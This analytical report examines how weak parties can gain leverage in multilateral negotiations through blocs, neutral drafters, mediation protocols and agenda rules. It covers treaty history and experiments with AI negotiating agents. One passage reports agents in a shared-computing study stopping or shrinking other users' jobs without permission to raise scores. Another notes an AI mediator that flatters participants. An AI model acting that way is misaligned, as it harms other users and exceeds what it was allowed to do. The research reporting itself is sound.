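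It is hard to say how much AOSIS members gain from the bloc itself. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, compared the positions of 58 countries on eight issues with what governments agreed in Cancún in 2010. A country scored 100 on an issue if it got exactly what it had asked for. Other things being equal, the largest economies scored over 30 points more than the smallest, and the countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points more than the least vulnerable. Delegation size made no measurable difference once Weiler allowed for the size of the economy.

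This seems to count against the idea that sending more people to more meetings brings better results. But a country doesn't need a large delegation if its bloc attends meetings on its behalf, and Weiler did not test bloc membership. Countries with extreme demands also scored badly, partly because a compromise among nearly 200 countries tends to end up near the average position. AOSIS may therefore score poorly on emissions even if its demands shifted the result.

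### Why joining forces can cost a party money

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that, in theory, bargaining jointly can leave parties worse off. Suppose three equal parties must agree unanimously on how to divide a surplus. Nash's solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge into a single bargainer, the pair and the outsider each get half. The pair must share its half, so each member gets a quarter.

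This happens because under unanimity each party gains from its power to refuse. Two separate parties can each block the deal, so the outsider has to satisfy both, but once they merge it has to satisfy only the bloc. In the Baron–Ferejohn game described earlier, merging also lowers the pair's chance of proposing from two in three to one in two, because the pair counts as one party when the proposer is drawn at random.

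The loss disappears if the rules still count the pair as two parties. With two of the three lottery tickets, the pair expects two thirds of the surplus, the same as its members would get separately. UN rules count blocs this way, since each member keeps its own seat, vote and right to speak. An online platform that gave a bloc's agent only one turn, like any other agent, would recreate Harsanyi's problem.

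Majority voting changes the calculation. In the earlier example, three parties with fallbacks of 40, 10 and 10 divide 100 points. The table shows what each weak party can expect if the two bargain separately, merge and count as one proposer, or merge but keep both turns.

| Voting rule | Separate | Merged, one turn | Merged, both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | 23.3 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Two of three votes | 37.3 | 36.7 | 42 |

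Under majority rule, the two weak parties control the outcome if they vote together. When they propose, they can keep all 100 points. When the strong party proposes, it has to offer them 52 points in total if they have kept both turns. But even under majority rule, the bloc gains only if it doesn't lose a turn by merging. As before, the figures assume that the strong party can't walk away.

### Refusals that others believe

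A bloc can make a refusal more credible, a gain that Harsanyi's calculation omits because he assumes everyone believes a refusal. In practice, a small state that threatens to block a deal may be bluffing, or may give in under pressure from a donor. The chair can also overrule a small state, as happened to Bolivia, but overruling a large bloc is much harder.

Weak parties that jointly refuse a deal can still face retaliation. Trade officials from small states have rated pooled expertise, greater political weight and a larger combined market as important benefits of negotiating in a group, but they did not think it much reduced the risk that powerful states would punish them.

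Blocs can give every party something close to a veto, even where the rules allow majority voting. Member governments in the Council of the European Union can pass most laws with roughly 71 to 74% of the votes. Yet from 1994 to 2006, the Council adopted an average of 82% of its legislative acts with no votes against or abstentions. Häge (2012), in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, explains this with a computer model in which governments join others with similar views until their group is large enough to block a decision.

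In a simplified example, twelve states have one vote each and a law needs nine votes to pass, so any four states can block it. If the states form three blocs of four, all three blocs have to agree, and a law passes unanimously or not at all. The states end up needing consensus even though each one only wanted to belong to a bloc that the others couldn't ignore.

The model also fits the fact that unanimous decisions remained common as the EU grew from 12 to 25 members, which is hard to square with other explanations, such as vote trading or a habit of compromise. The model implies that weak parties can protect themselves without a formal veto, though a state whose views nobody shares may still find no group to join.

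### How strong parties buy off members

A bloc gives outsiders a reason to offer its members separate deals. In the majority example, each weak party expects 42 points in a bloc that keeps both turns, and the strong party expects 16. The strong party can offer one of them 50 for its vote and keep the other 50. The defector gains 8 points and its former partner gets nothing, so each member has a reason to accept such a deal before the other does.

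Amrita Narlikar and John Odell studied a bloc that broke up in much this way. Before the WTO's 2001 meeting in Doha, about a dozen developing countries in the Like Minded Group demanded changes to the existing agreements before any new round of talks. They offered little in return and had no good plan for staying together. Several African members also belonged to a larger group that won legal permission at Doha for its special access to the European market. By the end, India was holding out almost alone. It got a statement from the chair that talks on investment and other new subjects would need explicit consensus, but ministers still launched the round.

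Another bloc held together better at the WTO's meeting in Cancún in September 2003. The United States and the EU had published a joint plan on farm trade that would have let them keep much of their support for farmers. Brazil, India, China, South Africa and more than a dozen other developing countries responded with their own plan. They became known as the G20, a separate group from the G20 of large economies. El Salvador left during the meeting under American pressure, but the others stayed. The meeting collapsed, mainly over the new subjects. In 2004 WTO members agreed in principle to end export subsidies for farm goods, one of the bloc's main demands.

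The G20 had a proposal that its members could defend and improve, whereas the Like Minded Group mostly had a list of grievances. But the G20 also included Brazil, India and China, whose markets other countries wanted access to. Several smaller Latin American members left soon after Cancún, while hoping for trade agreements with the United States. A bloc of only weak parties can't count on the same bargaining power.

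The smallest members of a bloc are often the easiest to split from it. In the UN General Assembly, about 10% of the G77 vote against the group's majority in a given year. These are typically small island states under outside pressure, according to The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024).

### When members want different things

Blocs can also split on their own. Betzold and colleagues counted how often AOSIS members mentioned emission cuts in their written submissions. Submissions by the group as a whole accounted for 71% of these mentions from 1995 to 2000, but only 19% from 2006 to 2011. Most of the individual members' submissions still repeated or reinforced the group's position, however.

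AOSIS members disagreed about forests. Papua New Guinea and Guyana, which have large forests, wanted to sell carbon credits for protecting them. Tuvalu, a group of low-lying atolls, opposed such credits. AOSIS made no joint submission on payments for avoiding deforestation. After some members endorsed the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which Tuvalu had fought, one delegate spoke of a possible sense of betrayal in the group. The alliance survived because its members agreed on what mattered most to them and left one another free to take their own positions on the rest.

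Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen, in *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, compared governments' speeches at climate conferences from 2010 to 2016. Members of small blocs of vulnerable developing countries tended to speak about the same things. Shared vulnerability had no such effect in blocs that mixed rich and poor countries. Similar speeches don't prove that a bloc made its members agree, since countries that already agree are more likely to form one.

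Joining more blocs does not always help a weak party, because taking part in them can use up the capacity they were meant to save. Most developing countries now belong to several blocs, and Betzold and Castro (2017) warn in *Coalition Dynamics in Climate Negotiations* that small delegations may lack the people to take part in all of them.

### Do AI agents make reliable allies?

Researchers have only begun to study blocs of AI agents, and most experiments involve too few agents to form one. The Princeton thesis discussed earlier included some games with more than two agents. In its preliminary results, a more capable agent could keep its advantage in a group, and sometimes increase it. An agent can do this through coalitions or through focal points, which are outcomes that stand out so clearly that everybody settles on them. An agent that is good at making its own proposal look like the obvious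 one may not need to win over its opponents one at a time.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) shows how uneven influence in a group can be. Ten agents, each running a different open model, responded to legal dilemmas about AI. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, and the winner earned ten points. Of 120 rounds, 90 produced a winner, so equally persuasive models would have won nine each. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Llama 2 is older than Llama 3, so a newer model isn't always more persuasive.

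Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models favors strong arguers, whereas groups of identical models give agents more equal chances of winning. The first claim is well supported, but the second is true almost by definition, because five copies of one model can't differ in skill. Gemma 3 won 1% of the time in mixed groups and 19% among its own copies, but five equal agents would each win about 20% of the time however badly they argued.

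The agents also switched sides often, joining or leaving the winning side 39% of the time from one round to the next. They had no private interests to defend and no private channel, so the game resembles a caucus without rules. There, the agent that argued best would probably write the mandate, and a weak agent that joined for protection from a strong opponent might end up following a strong ally instead.

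Loyalty between coalition partners can fade even when agents remember past favors. *SCARCE* (2026) describes AI agents that bid against each other while working on long coding projects. Some stayed loyal to their partners for several rounds, but fewer did as bidding grew more competitive. Bids rose further when one agent had a larger budget than the others.

### Spotting the saboteur isn't enough

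A bloc also has to deal with members who don't want it to succeed. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues to settle, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. The same five agents played 20 games with different projects. After each game, each agent could update a private score of how much it trusted each of the others.

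The honest agents were good at identifying the saboteur. By the fifth game of the main setup, 82.5 to 100% of their assessments gave it the lowest trust score. But identifying it didn't reliably help them. In a version with one tough bargainer and three more flexible honest agents, Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores, 35.5 to 45% with scores alone, and 58 to 68.5% with scores and advice on using them.

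The advice worked partly because the scores were accurate. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers but kept the advice, Grok reached a deal in 55.5% of games. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less from the advice, although it was often better at identifying the saboteur.

These failures occurred even though every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and their four votes were enough to pass it. Some held out for better terms. Others expected the saboteur to vote no, assumed the deal would fail, and defeated it by voting no themselves. A private meeting in which the four agreed to vote for one deal might have solved the problem, but this is a guess because Sarker and colleagues gave their agents no such channel.

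### What a caucus for agents would need

Agents in a bloc first need a channel that the other side can't read. Small states have suffered without one. When the EU negotiated trade agreements with several groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, many of them relied on European officials to learn what the other groups were doing. This made it easier for the EU to play them off against each other. A bloc of agents would also have to check who its members are, or an opponent could join under another name.

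If every member of the bloc tells the others the least it would accept, a defector can sell that information. A neutral program could instead collect these limits and report only whether a proposed deal satisfies them all.

The caucus also needs a mandate that binds both the spokesperson and the members. It should state which terms the spokesperson may accept, how the members will share the gains, and when the spokesperson must come back for new instructions. West African countries negotiated in Brussels without one. An official from the region said they rarely met before sessions, accepted things there, and realized back home that they shouldn't have. But a mandate that members can change only by consensus makes a bloc of states slow to respond. The delay should be shorter for agents, which can consult one another in seconds.

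Each agent could submit its demands before any discussion starts, to limit the influence of the best arguer. The bloc could also require that its position leave every member better off than its fallback. *NomicLaw*'s results suggest that a rule of this kind is needed, though the paper didn't test one.

Finally, the caucus needs a rule on separate deals. A complete ban is simple, but it may trap a member whose needs have changed. The caucus could instead require that any separate offer go to all members on the same terms. In the earlier example, the strong party would then have to give each weak party 50 points and keep nothing, so it would have no reason to make the offer. Like a ban, this rule works only if members can't hide a deal or leave the bloc without penalty, which depends on how the platform enforces its rules.

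### Isn't a bloc of sellers a cartel?

If ten shops' agents meet in private, agree on a minimum price and refuse to sell for less, they have formed a cartel. States can do this in treaty talks because competition law doesn't govern treaties, but companies can't, even through software. The European Commission's guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee.

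Weakness is not a general defense against a charge of price fixing. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Many people agreed that the fees were too low, but the Court still treated the boycott as illegal price fixing.

Lawmakers have made exceptions for some weak sellers. American law lets employees bargain through unions and lets farmers sell their products through cooperatives. Since 2022 the European Commission has said that self-employed people who work alone may bargain collectively in certain cases, for example with a large digital platform. In Australia, businesses with a turnover below 10 million Australian dollars have been able to bargain as a group since 2021 if they file a short notice. The exemption doesn't cover collective boycotts, which would be the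 group's strongest threat.

Buyers usually have more freedom than sellers to negotiate jointly. Under the European guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to raise competition concerns if the members' combined share is at most 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. EU competition law applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover households that buy for their own use. Agents for fifty families could therefore negotiate a joint electricity contract with much less legal risk than agents for fifty electricity suppliers would face in agreeing on a price.

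The objection matters regardless of the law. A bloc of small sellers that can stand up to a supermarket chain may be able to overcharge a corner shop. By the Nash benchmark, the bloc would then be the stronger party and the exploiter. A platform could reduce this risk by limiting blocs to small members, capping their combined market share and letting them bargain jointly only with much larger parties. It would also have to monitor the private channel, since competitors who exchange their minimum prices there could then fix prices for everyone else.

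## Does it help the weak if a neutral party writes the draft?

Even a well-organized bloc usually ends up arguing over a text that somebody else wrote. In large treaty talks, the chair or the secretariat often writes it, and a small state has good reason to prefer either to a powerful government. A third party's draft makes the talks much easier for a small delegation to follow, but whether it also brings better terms depends on who can get the drafter to change it.

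### Why the first full text matters

Suppose 150 states are negotiating a clause on fishing rights. Sixty want version A, sixty want version B, and thirty don't mind. If the drafter changes the text only when most states ask for it, whichever version went in first stays by default. The states that prefer the other version have to find allies to change it, even though they never lost a vote.

A drafter who knows how far each side would go has even more room to favor one of them. In the used-goods example, the seller would accept as little as 20 and the buyer would pay up to 40. A mediator who knows both limits can set the price at 38, and the buyer still does better by signing than by refusing. The proposer in Ali's games had similar power, since it alone decided which plan reached the vote.

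In return, everyone has only one document to read. A delegation of four that can't analyze dozens of rival proposals can still go through one text and say which articles it can't accept.

### The Law of the Sea conference

The best-known use of a single negotiating text came when about 150 governments negotiated rules for the oceans. They began in 1973 without a draft treaty. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock at the 1975 session in Geneva. Delegations then asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one text each. The chairs had no instructions on substance, according to a United Nations history (2014). They could choose among the existing proposals or write something new, and they finished within three weeks.

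The president's note in the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975) described the text as a procedural device and only a basis for negotiation. Every delegation kept the right to propose amendments. In practice, delegations found the text hard to change. The chairs, whose power the United Nations history describes as "enormous," largely decided for themselves whether to revise it.

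Delegations criticized the text, and the chairs issued a revised version in 1976 and a combined document in 1977. That year Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, altered a compromise on mining after delegates had finished discussing it, and the United States protested. The conference then allowed its drafters to change the text only if a proposal had widespread and substantial support. Seven smaller groups worked on the hardest questions.

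In April 1982 the conference decided that it had exhausted all efforts at consensus, and the United States asked for a vote. Governments had to accept or reject the package as a whole, because a country couldn't exempt itself from an article unless the treaty expressly allowed it. The 130 votes in favor were enough to adopt the treaty, but they didn't show that the drafts had served every weak state.

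Landlocked countries wanted narrow national zones so that more of the sea would remain common property. Countries with long coastlines, rich and poor, wanted to control resources up to 200 nautical miles out. Miles (1977), in *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*, argued that coastal states had effectively captured the Group of 77, and that the revised text therefore failed landlocked and other geographically disadvantaged states. Miles was wrong to expect the conference to fail, but this criticism has held up better. The final treaty gives coastal states the 200 miles they wanted, and gives landlocked states transit to the sea and a claim to some of the fish that coastal states can't catch themselves.

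The chair's own country may have mattered too. Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, who chaired the committee on coastal zones in 1974, had a single text ready that year, but others persuaded him that the time was wrong. Miles reports that the text another chair issued in 1975 was not strikingly different from his. Venezuela had formally proposed a wide coastal zone in 1973, but this doesn't prove that Aguilar wrote for Venezuela, since many governments wanted the same thing. The episode shows that a chair with a finished draft can wait until deadlock makes delegates glad to have one.

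The 1975 draft favored developing countries on seabed mining. It put mining under the direct control of an international authority, much as they had proposed the year before. They kept part of this in the final treaty but lost most of it in the 1994 rewrite described earlier. A sympathetic drafter can write a text that favors weak parties but can't make strong parties join the treaty.

### What chairs and secretariats want

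According to the political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006), states give the chair of a negotiation three jobs: managing the agenda, brokering deals and representing the group. These jobs give the chair private knowledge of what each party could accept, as well as control over procedure. The chair needs that knowledge to find a deal, but can also use it to pick the deal it likes best from those that would pass.

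Tallberg (2009) draws mainly on evidence from the European Union, where governments take turns in the chair. The study found that they used the position both to make negotiations more efficient and to shape how the gains were distributed. A small state can benefit from this when it chairs, but a weak party that never chairs gets the more efficient talks and loses out when chairs favor their own preferences.

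John Odell, who studied WTO chairs, distinguished them by how much they intervene. Some mostly listen, diagnose the problem and carry messages. Others write compromise texts, and a few push the parties toward a particular outcome. Before the 2001 meeting in Doha, the chair of the WTO's main council, Stuart Harbinson, sent ministers a draft without the square brackets that usually mark disputed passages. Many developing countries complained that it hid their objections. A draft without brackets is easier to read, but a minister with a small delegation can't tell from it which passages are still disputed.

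However, chairs can't write whatever they like. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs at the United Nations, conclude that a chair can strongly affect the outcome but depends on the mandate, the decision rules and political support for the chair's initiatives. A chair may lose that support by offending a large state, but probably not by offending a small one such as Tuvalu.

A permanent secretariat has no national position, but it can still influence the draft. Joanna Depledge, who once worked for the climate secretariat, has described how its staff prepare texts that go out under the chair's name, which protects the secretariat's reputation for impartiality but also makes its influence hard to see. In *Managers of Global Change* (2009), Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner compared the staffs of several international environmental organizations and found large differences in influence.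 The climate secretariat was among the most tightly constrained because governments had so much at stake.

Sikina Jinnah's *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014) adds that secretariats have the most influence when governments' preferences are not yet firm and nobody else can easily do the staff's work. Both conditions describe small states well. Most of the small-state trade negotiators interviewed by Jones and Deere Birkbeck lacked clear priorities, so a secretariat could help them work out what they need or, if it is biased, decide it for them.

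### The Dunkel draft and the Danish text

In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, gave the Uruguay Round negotiators a draft of more than 400 pages. Much of it recorded what they had agreed in five years of talks. Where they had not agreed, Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups wrote their own compromises.

The draft included some things that weaker exporters wanted, such as a ten-year schedule for ending textile quotas and cuts in farm subsidies. It also included the patent rules that India and others had resisted, and it made the agreement a single package, so they could no longer choose to stay with the old rules. The fixed text bound the parties unevenly. Dunkel's draft would have required countries to cut the volume of their subsidized farm exports by 24%. The European Community refused, and in November 1992 it settled with the United States on 21%. Indian farmers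 protested in large numbers against the patent rules, but they remained almost unchanged in the final agreement.

Dunkel's draft mainly served the United States and Europe, though it included real concessions to exporters elsewhere. A weaker country was probably still better off with this draft than with one written by the United States, but only the strongest parties could reopen it.

The Danish government, which hosted the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, prepared its draft privately and showed it to selected countries. *The Guardian* published the draft on the second day of the conference. Developing-country critics calculated that it would let people in rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes of carbon each in 2050, and people in poor countries 1.44 tonnes. They also objected that it would weaken the UN's control over climate aid. Danish officials called it a working paper for consultation,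 but the Group of 77 saw it as an attempt by rich countries to settle the outcome in advance.

The Danish text's terms favored rich countries more clearly than Dunkel's did. The leak stopped the text from becoming the basis of the talks but also damaged the chair's credibility. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators*, treat trust as the link between what chairs do and their ability to mediate. After the leak, delegates had little reason to trust a Danish compromise. A small group of leaders wrote the final accord instead, so weak states did not get a better drafter by defeating the Danish text.

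### A mediator that changes one clause at a time

*Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) turned the single negotiating text into a computer protocol before AI agents could negotiate in ordinary language. Two simulated agents negotiate a contract with 100 possible clauses, each either in or out. That allows about 10³⁰ contracts, too many to check one by one.

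The value of one clause depends on the others, much as a delivery deadline matters more if there is a penalty for missing it. An agent's utility is

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it is not. H is the agent's private table of what each pair of clauses is worth to it, filled with random values between −1 and +1. The basic protocol works as follows:

1. The mediator proposes a random contract.
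2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If both accept, the mediator keeps this contract as its new base. If not, it returns to the last one that both accepted.
4. The mediator adds or removes one clause at random and calls another vote.

This continues for a fixed number of proposals. An agent that accepts only improvements easily gets stuck, because every single change may hurt one side even when ten changes together would help both. Klein and colleagues therefore tried a second kind of agent, which sometimes accepts a contract that is worse for it. It does so with probability

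P = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T)),

where ΔU is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. At a temperature of 10, the agent accepts a loss of 5 about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the same loss less than 1% of the time. The method, known as simulated annealing, lets the agent pass through bad contracts early on to reach better ones later.

The table gives each agent's result as a fraction of the best it could have got from any contract. The last column compares the two agents' combined utility with the highest possible total.

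| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's result | Agent 2's result | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts a loss | Never accepts a loss | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Never accepts a loss | Accepts temporary losses | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Accepts temporary losses | Accepts temporary losses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A neutral mediator that changes contract clauses at random does not protect a flexible agent from a stubborn one, which gets nearly everything it could want. Two flexible agents do well, but each agent does better by being stubborn, whatever the other side does. Two self-interested agents therefore both refuse any change that would make them worse off, and they end up with a poor contract.

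The flexible agent can't easily protect itself by watching its opponent. In the companion paper, *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) tested an agent that began by accepting losses and stopped once it recognized a stubborn opponent. It scored 340 points to the opponent's 500, while an agent that never stopped scored 180 to its opponent's 700. But recognizing the opponent took several hundred proposals, and the agents had already settled 40 to 60% of the final value in the first 100.

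### Letting the mediator take the risk

The mediator can solve this by accepting the temporary losses itself. It sometimes continues from a contract that one or both agents have rejected, and does so less often as time goes on, so both agents can stay stubborn. Plain yes-or-no votes gave disappointing results, so Klein and colleagues let agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong yes counts 1, a weak yes 0, a weak no −1 and a strong no −2. The mediator accepts a contract if the sum is at least zero, so a strong yes can override a weak no. This brought the combined result to about 99% of the maximum.

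Letting agents mark votes as strong also rewarded exaggeration. An agent that marked every vote as strong got 0.93, compared with 0.66 for an honest opponent. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't solve this, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. A running limit on overrides worked. At no point could one agent's total exceed the other's by more than three. An honest agent then got 0.81 against an exaggerator's 0.78, and two honest agents got 0.84 each. The honest agent did better than the exaggerator because it used its overrides where they mattered, while the exaggerator wasted them on small gains.

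This is a promising protection for an agent that bargains poorly, because the agent only has to know which contracts it prefers and by roughly how much. It doesn't have to detect bluffing or argue back. But both simulated agents judged contracts equally well, so we can't tell from the result how a weaker model would fare. The limit also counts all overrides equally, even though one ruinous clause can outweigh three small wins. Each side would still need a final vote on whether to accept the contract or take its fallback.

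Klein and colleagues also recognized that parties may not trust a mediator that can ignore their votes, so they proposed an alternative without one. The agents take turns proposing changes, a dice roll that both can see decides whether to follow up on a rejected contract, and an agent gives the other a token for each override. This procedure did as well as the mediator and took about 200 exchanges, compared with the mediator's 2,500 proposals, many of which were nonsensical random changes.

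A mediator that understood the contract could waste far fewer drafts, but it would have to learn what the parties want. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts auctions that require all parties to reveal their complete preferences at the start with a mediator that asks a series of questions and stops when it finds a deal that no party can improve for itself without hurting another. Answering questions would be safer for a weak party because it would reveal less to a drafter it may not trust.

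### What AI mediators do differently

Language models can now make such proposals in plain words. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator running on GPT-5. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about every issue.

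The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey and pay for shipping in exchange for a full refund, and that both sides update their reviews, whereas a human mediator would say that both sides had to compromise.

When the two sides' priorities differed more, sellers did better with the AI mediator relative to a human one (p = 0.04). Different priorities leave room for joint gains. If the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller about the bad review, each can give up the thing it values less. The same pattern narrowly missed statistical significance for both sides' combined points (p = 0.056) and was weaker still for the buyer alone. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator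 and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

There is therefore strong evidence that AI mediators suggest more trades, but only modest evidence that people gain from them. The human mediators were novices, and the buyer was always an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Hale and Gratch didn't make one side a weaker negotiator than the other, so the experiment doesn't show who would gain most from a mediator's help.

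Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI system with professional mediators, though only in preparing one person for a dispute between roommates. The AI system's estimates of what the 38 participants cared about had a 36% lower error, but it voiced approval in 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the professionals. People rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI system and less important after talking to a professional. A mediator that flatters each side in private could make both less willing to accept its draft, though new instructions later cut the AI system's rate of approval to 17%.

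The Habermas Machine, an earlier system that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, came close to a full single-text procedure. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system generated several possible group statements. Bergen and Kraus explain that it ranked these using a model that predicted how much each person would like them. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the revisions incorporated minority criticism. However, nobody had money at stake, so participants had little reason to misstate their views.

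### One agent for everyone

If an AI system can write the draft, the parties might not need agents of their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this by comparing a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. The clinic row gives the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

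| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

A fourth setting is more relevant to protecting individuals. Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 65 to 77% of runs with separate agents, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

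The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the check. For Sonnet 5, the check raised the rate from 30% to 62%.

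These results favor a common drafter when the parties are willing to say honestly what they need, which rival firms often aren't. A group can also score well while some of its members are treated unfairly. In the computing task, agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. An efficient coordinator could also leave one user with nothing because that user's work was worth least to the group.

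Separate agents can also get good results without a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's separate agents stricter booking instructions, the agents succeeded in 95% of cases with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, better than the coordinators. A weak party could therefore keep its own agent and still benefit from common rules.

### What an AI drafter must satisfy

The stronger party should not choose the model that writes the draft. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the buyer and the AI mediator both ran on OpenAI models, which would worry a seller in a real dispute. Even if the mediator is honest, a side that can use the same model in private could test many versions of its submission and send the one that gets the most favorable draft. Commercial arbitration suggests a remedy in which each side strikes the models it distrusts from a list, and one of the rest is drawn at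 random after both sides have submitted their positions.

The drafter should also give the same terms to parties with the same interests, however well they write. This is a concern because Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models acting as judges tended to favor longer answers. A platform could test a drafter by submitting the same needs twice, once in polished legal prose and once in clumsy sentences, and comparing the drafts. If the price changes from 30 to 34, writing style is affecting the terms. None of the mediation experiments here included such a test. Klein's protocol avoids the problem by giving every agent the same four votes. An AI drafter could do something similar by taking rankings and limits from a form and using free text only to explain them.

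Somebody must be able to check the revisions. The drafter should keep every version, record which objection led to each change, and list the objections it rejected. It should not be able to issue a final text while any objection remains unread. A running count of whose objections it overruled, as in Klein's protocol, would show whether it consistently favored one side. The model's own explanation isn't enough, since it can sound reasonable and still be wrong. A better check is to run the drafter again with the parties' names swapped and see whether each set of interests still gets the same terms. The auditor would need each side's private limits for this, so those records should stay sealed from the other side.

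## Which agenda and timetable rules help parties with few resources?

Someone has to decide what the parties discuss, in what order, and for how long. These choices can determine the result even if the draft text stays the same. They are hardest on small delegations, because three people can't attend six meetings at once or negotiate through two nights in a row.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

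Suppose three firms that share a warehouse have to choose one way of shipping their goods. They rank the options differently.

| Firm | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Rail | Road | Sea |
| Birch | Road | Sea | Rail |
| Cedar | Sea | Rail | Road |

When the parties vote on two options at a time, rail beats road with the votes of Ash and Cedar, road beats sea with the votes of Ash and Birch, and sea beats rail with the votes of Birch and Cedar. Every option loses to one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

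Now suppose the chair holds two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second:

- Rail against road, then the winner against sea: sea wins.
- Road against sea, then the winner against rail: rail wins.
- Sea against rail, then the winner against road: road wins.

The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order, even though nobody miscounts a vote.

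A party that looks ahead can limit the damage. In the first order, Ash votes for rail in the first round and ends up with sea, its last choice. If Ash votes for road instead, road beats rail and then sea, and Ash gets its second choice. An agent that considers only the vote in front of it would miss this. But the chair keeps its power even if all three firms look ahead. It can still get rail by starting with sea against rail. Cedar then votes for rail, because sea would go on to lose to road, Cedar's last choice.

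If three voters rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle only about 6% of the time, in 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. But when three parties divide a fixed sum by majority vote, cycles are unavoidable, because two of them can always gain by taking something from the third.

Consensus prevents the chair from leading the parties around a cycle, since everyone would have to agree to each change. But if a refusal would end the talks and all three firms prefer any shipping to none, they will accept whatever the chair proposes first. The advantage then goes to the first option proposed instead of the last. Drawing the order by lot, after the list of options has closed, would prevent the chair from choosing the order under either rule.

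### What comes up, and when

Treaty talks limit control over the agenda in several ways, each with a weakness. In the climate talks, any party can propose an agenda item, and items that a session doesn't finish carry over to the next one. This helps small states, because proposing an item takes almost no resources and the chair can't let an unfinished item lapse. But governments adopt the agenda by consensus, so any of them can keep an item off it. Island states first asked for money for climate damage in 1991, but funding for it didn't become its own agenda item until 2022, two weeks before governments agreed to create the loss and damage fund.

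Circulating texts in advance helps delegations that read slowly or need instructions from home. Under the climate convention, the secretariat must send out the text of a proposed protocol or amendment at least six months before the session that is to adopt it. The rule doesn't stop later changes. Negotiators produced an 86-page text in February 2015, in time to meet the deadline for the Paris conference that December, and then rewrote much of it. The rule also doesn't cover other documents. In Copenhagen in 2009, most delegations first saw the accord in the middle of the night, and the chair gave them an hour to consider it.

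Limits on parallel meetings help small delegations. Klöck and Castro explain that the climate conferences have a formal limit of two meetings at a time, but it doesn't count informal consultations. Parties later tried to keep the total to six, but many countries have fewer than six delegates. Lima still had 17 meetings at once, so neither limit achieved much. A limit that counts only formal meetings also gives organizers a reason to hold more meetings informally.

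A deadline helps parties that can't afford to stay, provided that it holds. It also gives power to whoever makes the last proposal, because the others must then choose between that proposal and their fallback. A party that badly needs a deal may therefore do worse with a firm deadline than without one. (Between two agents, much also depends on how patient each one is.)

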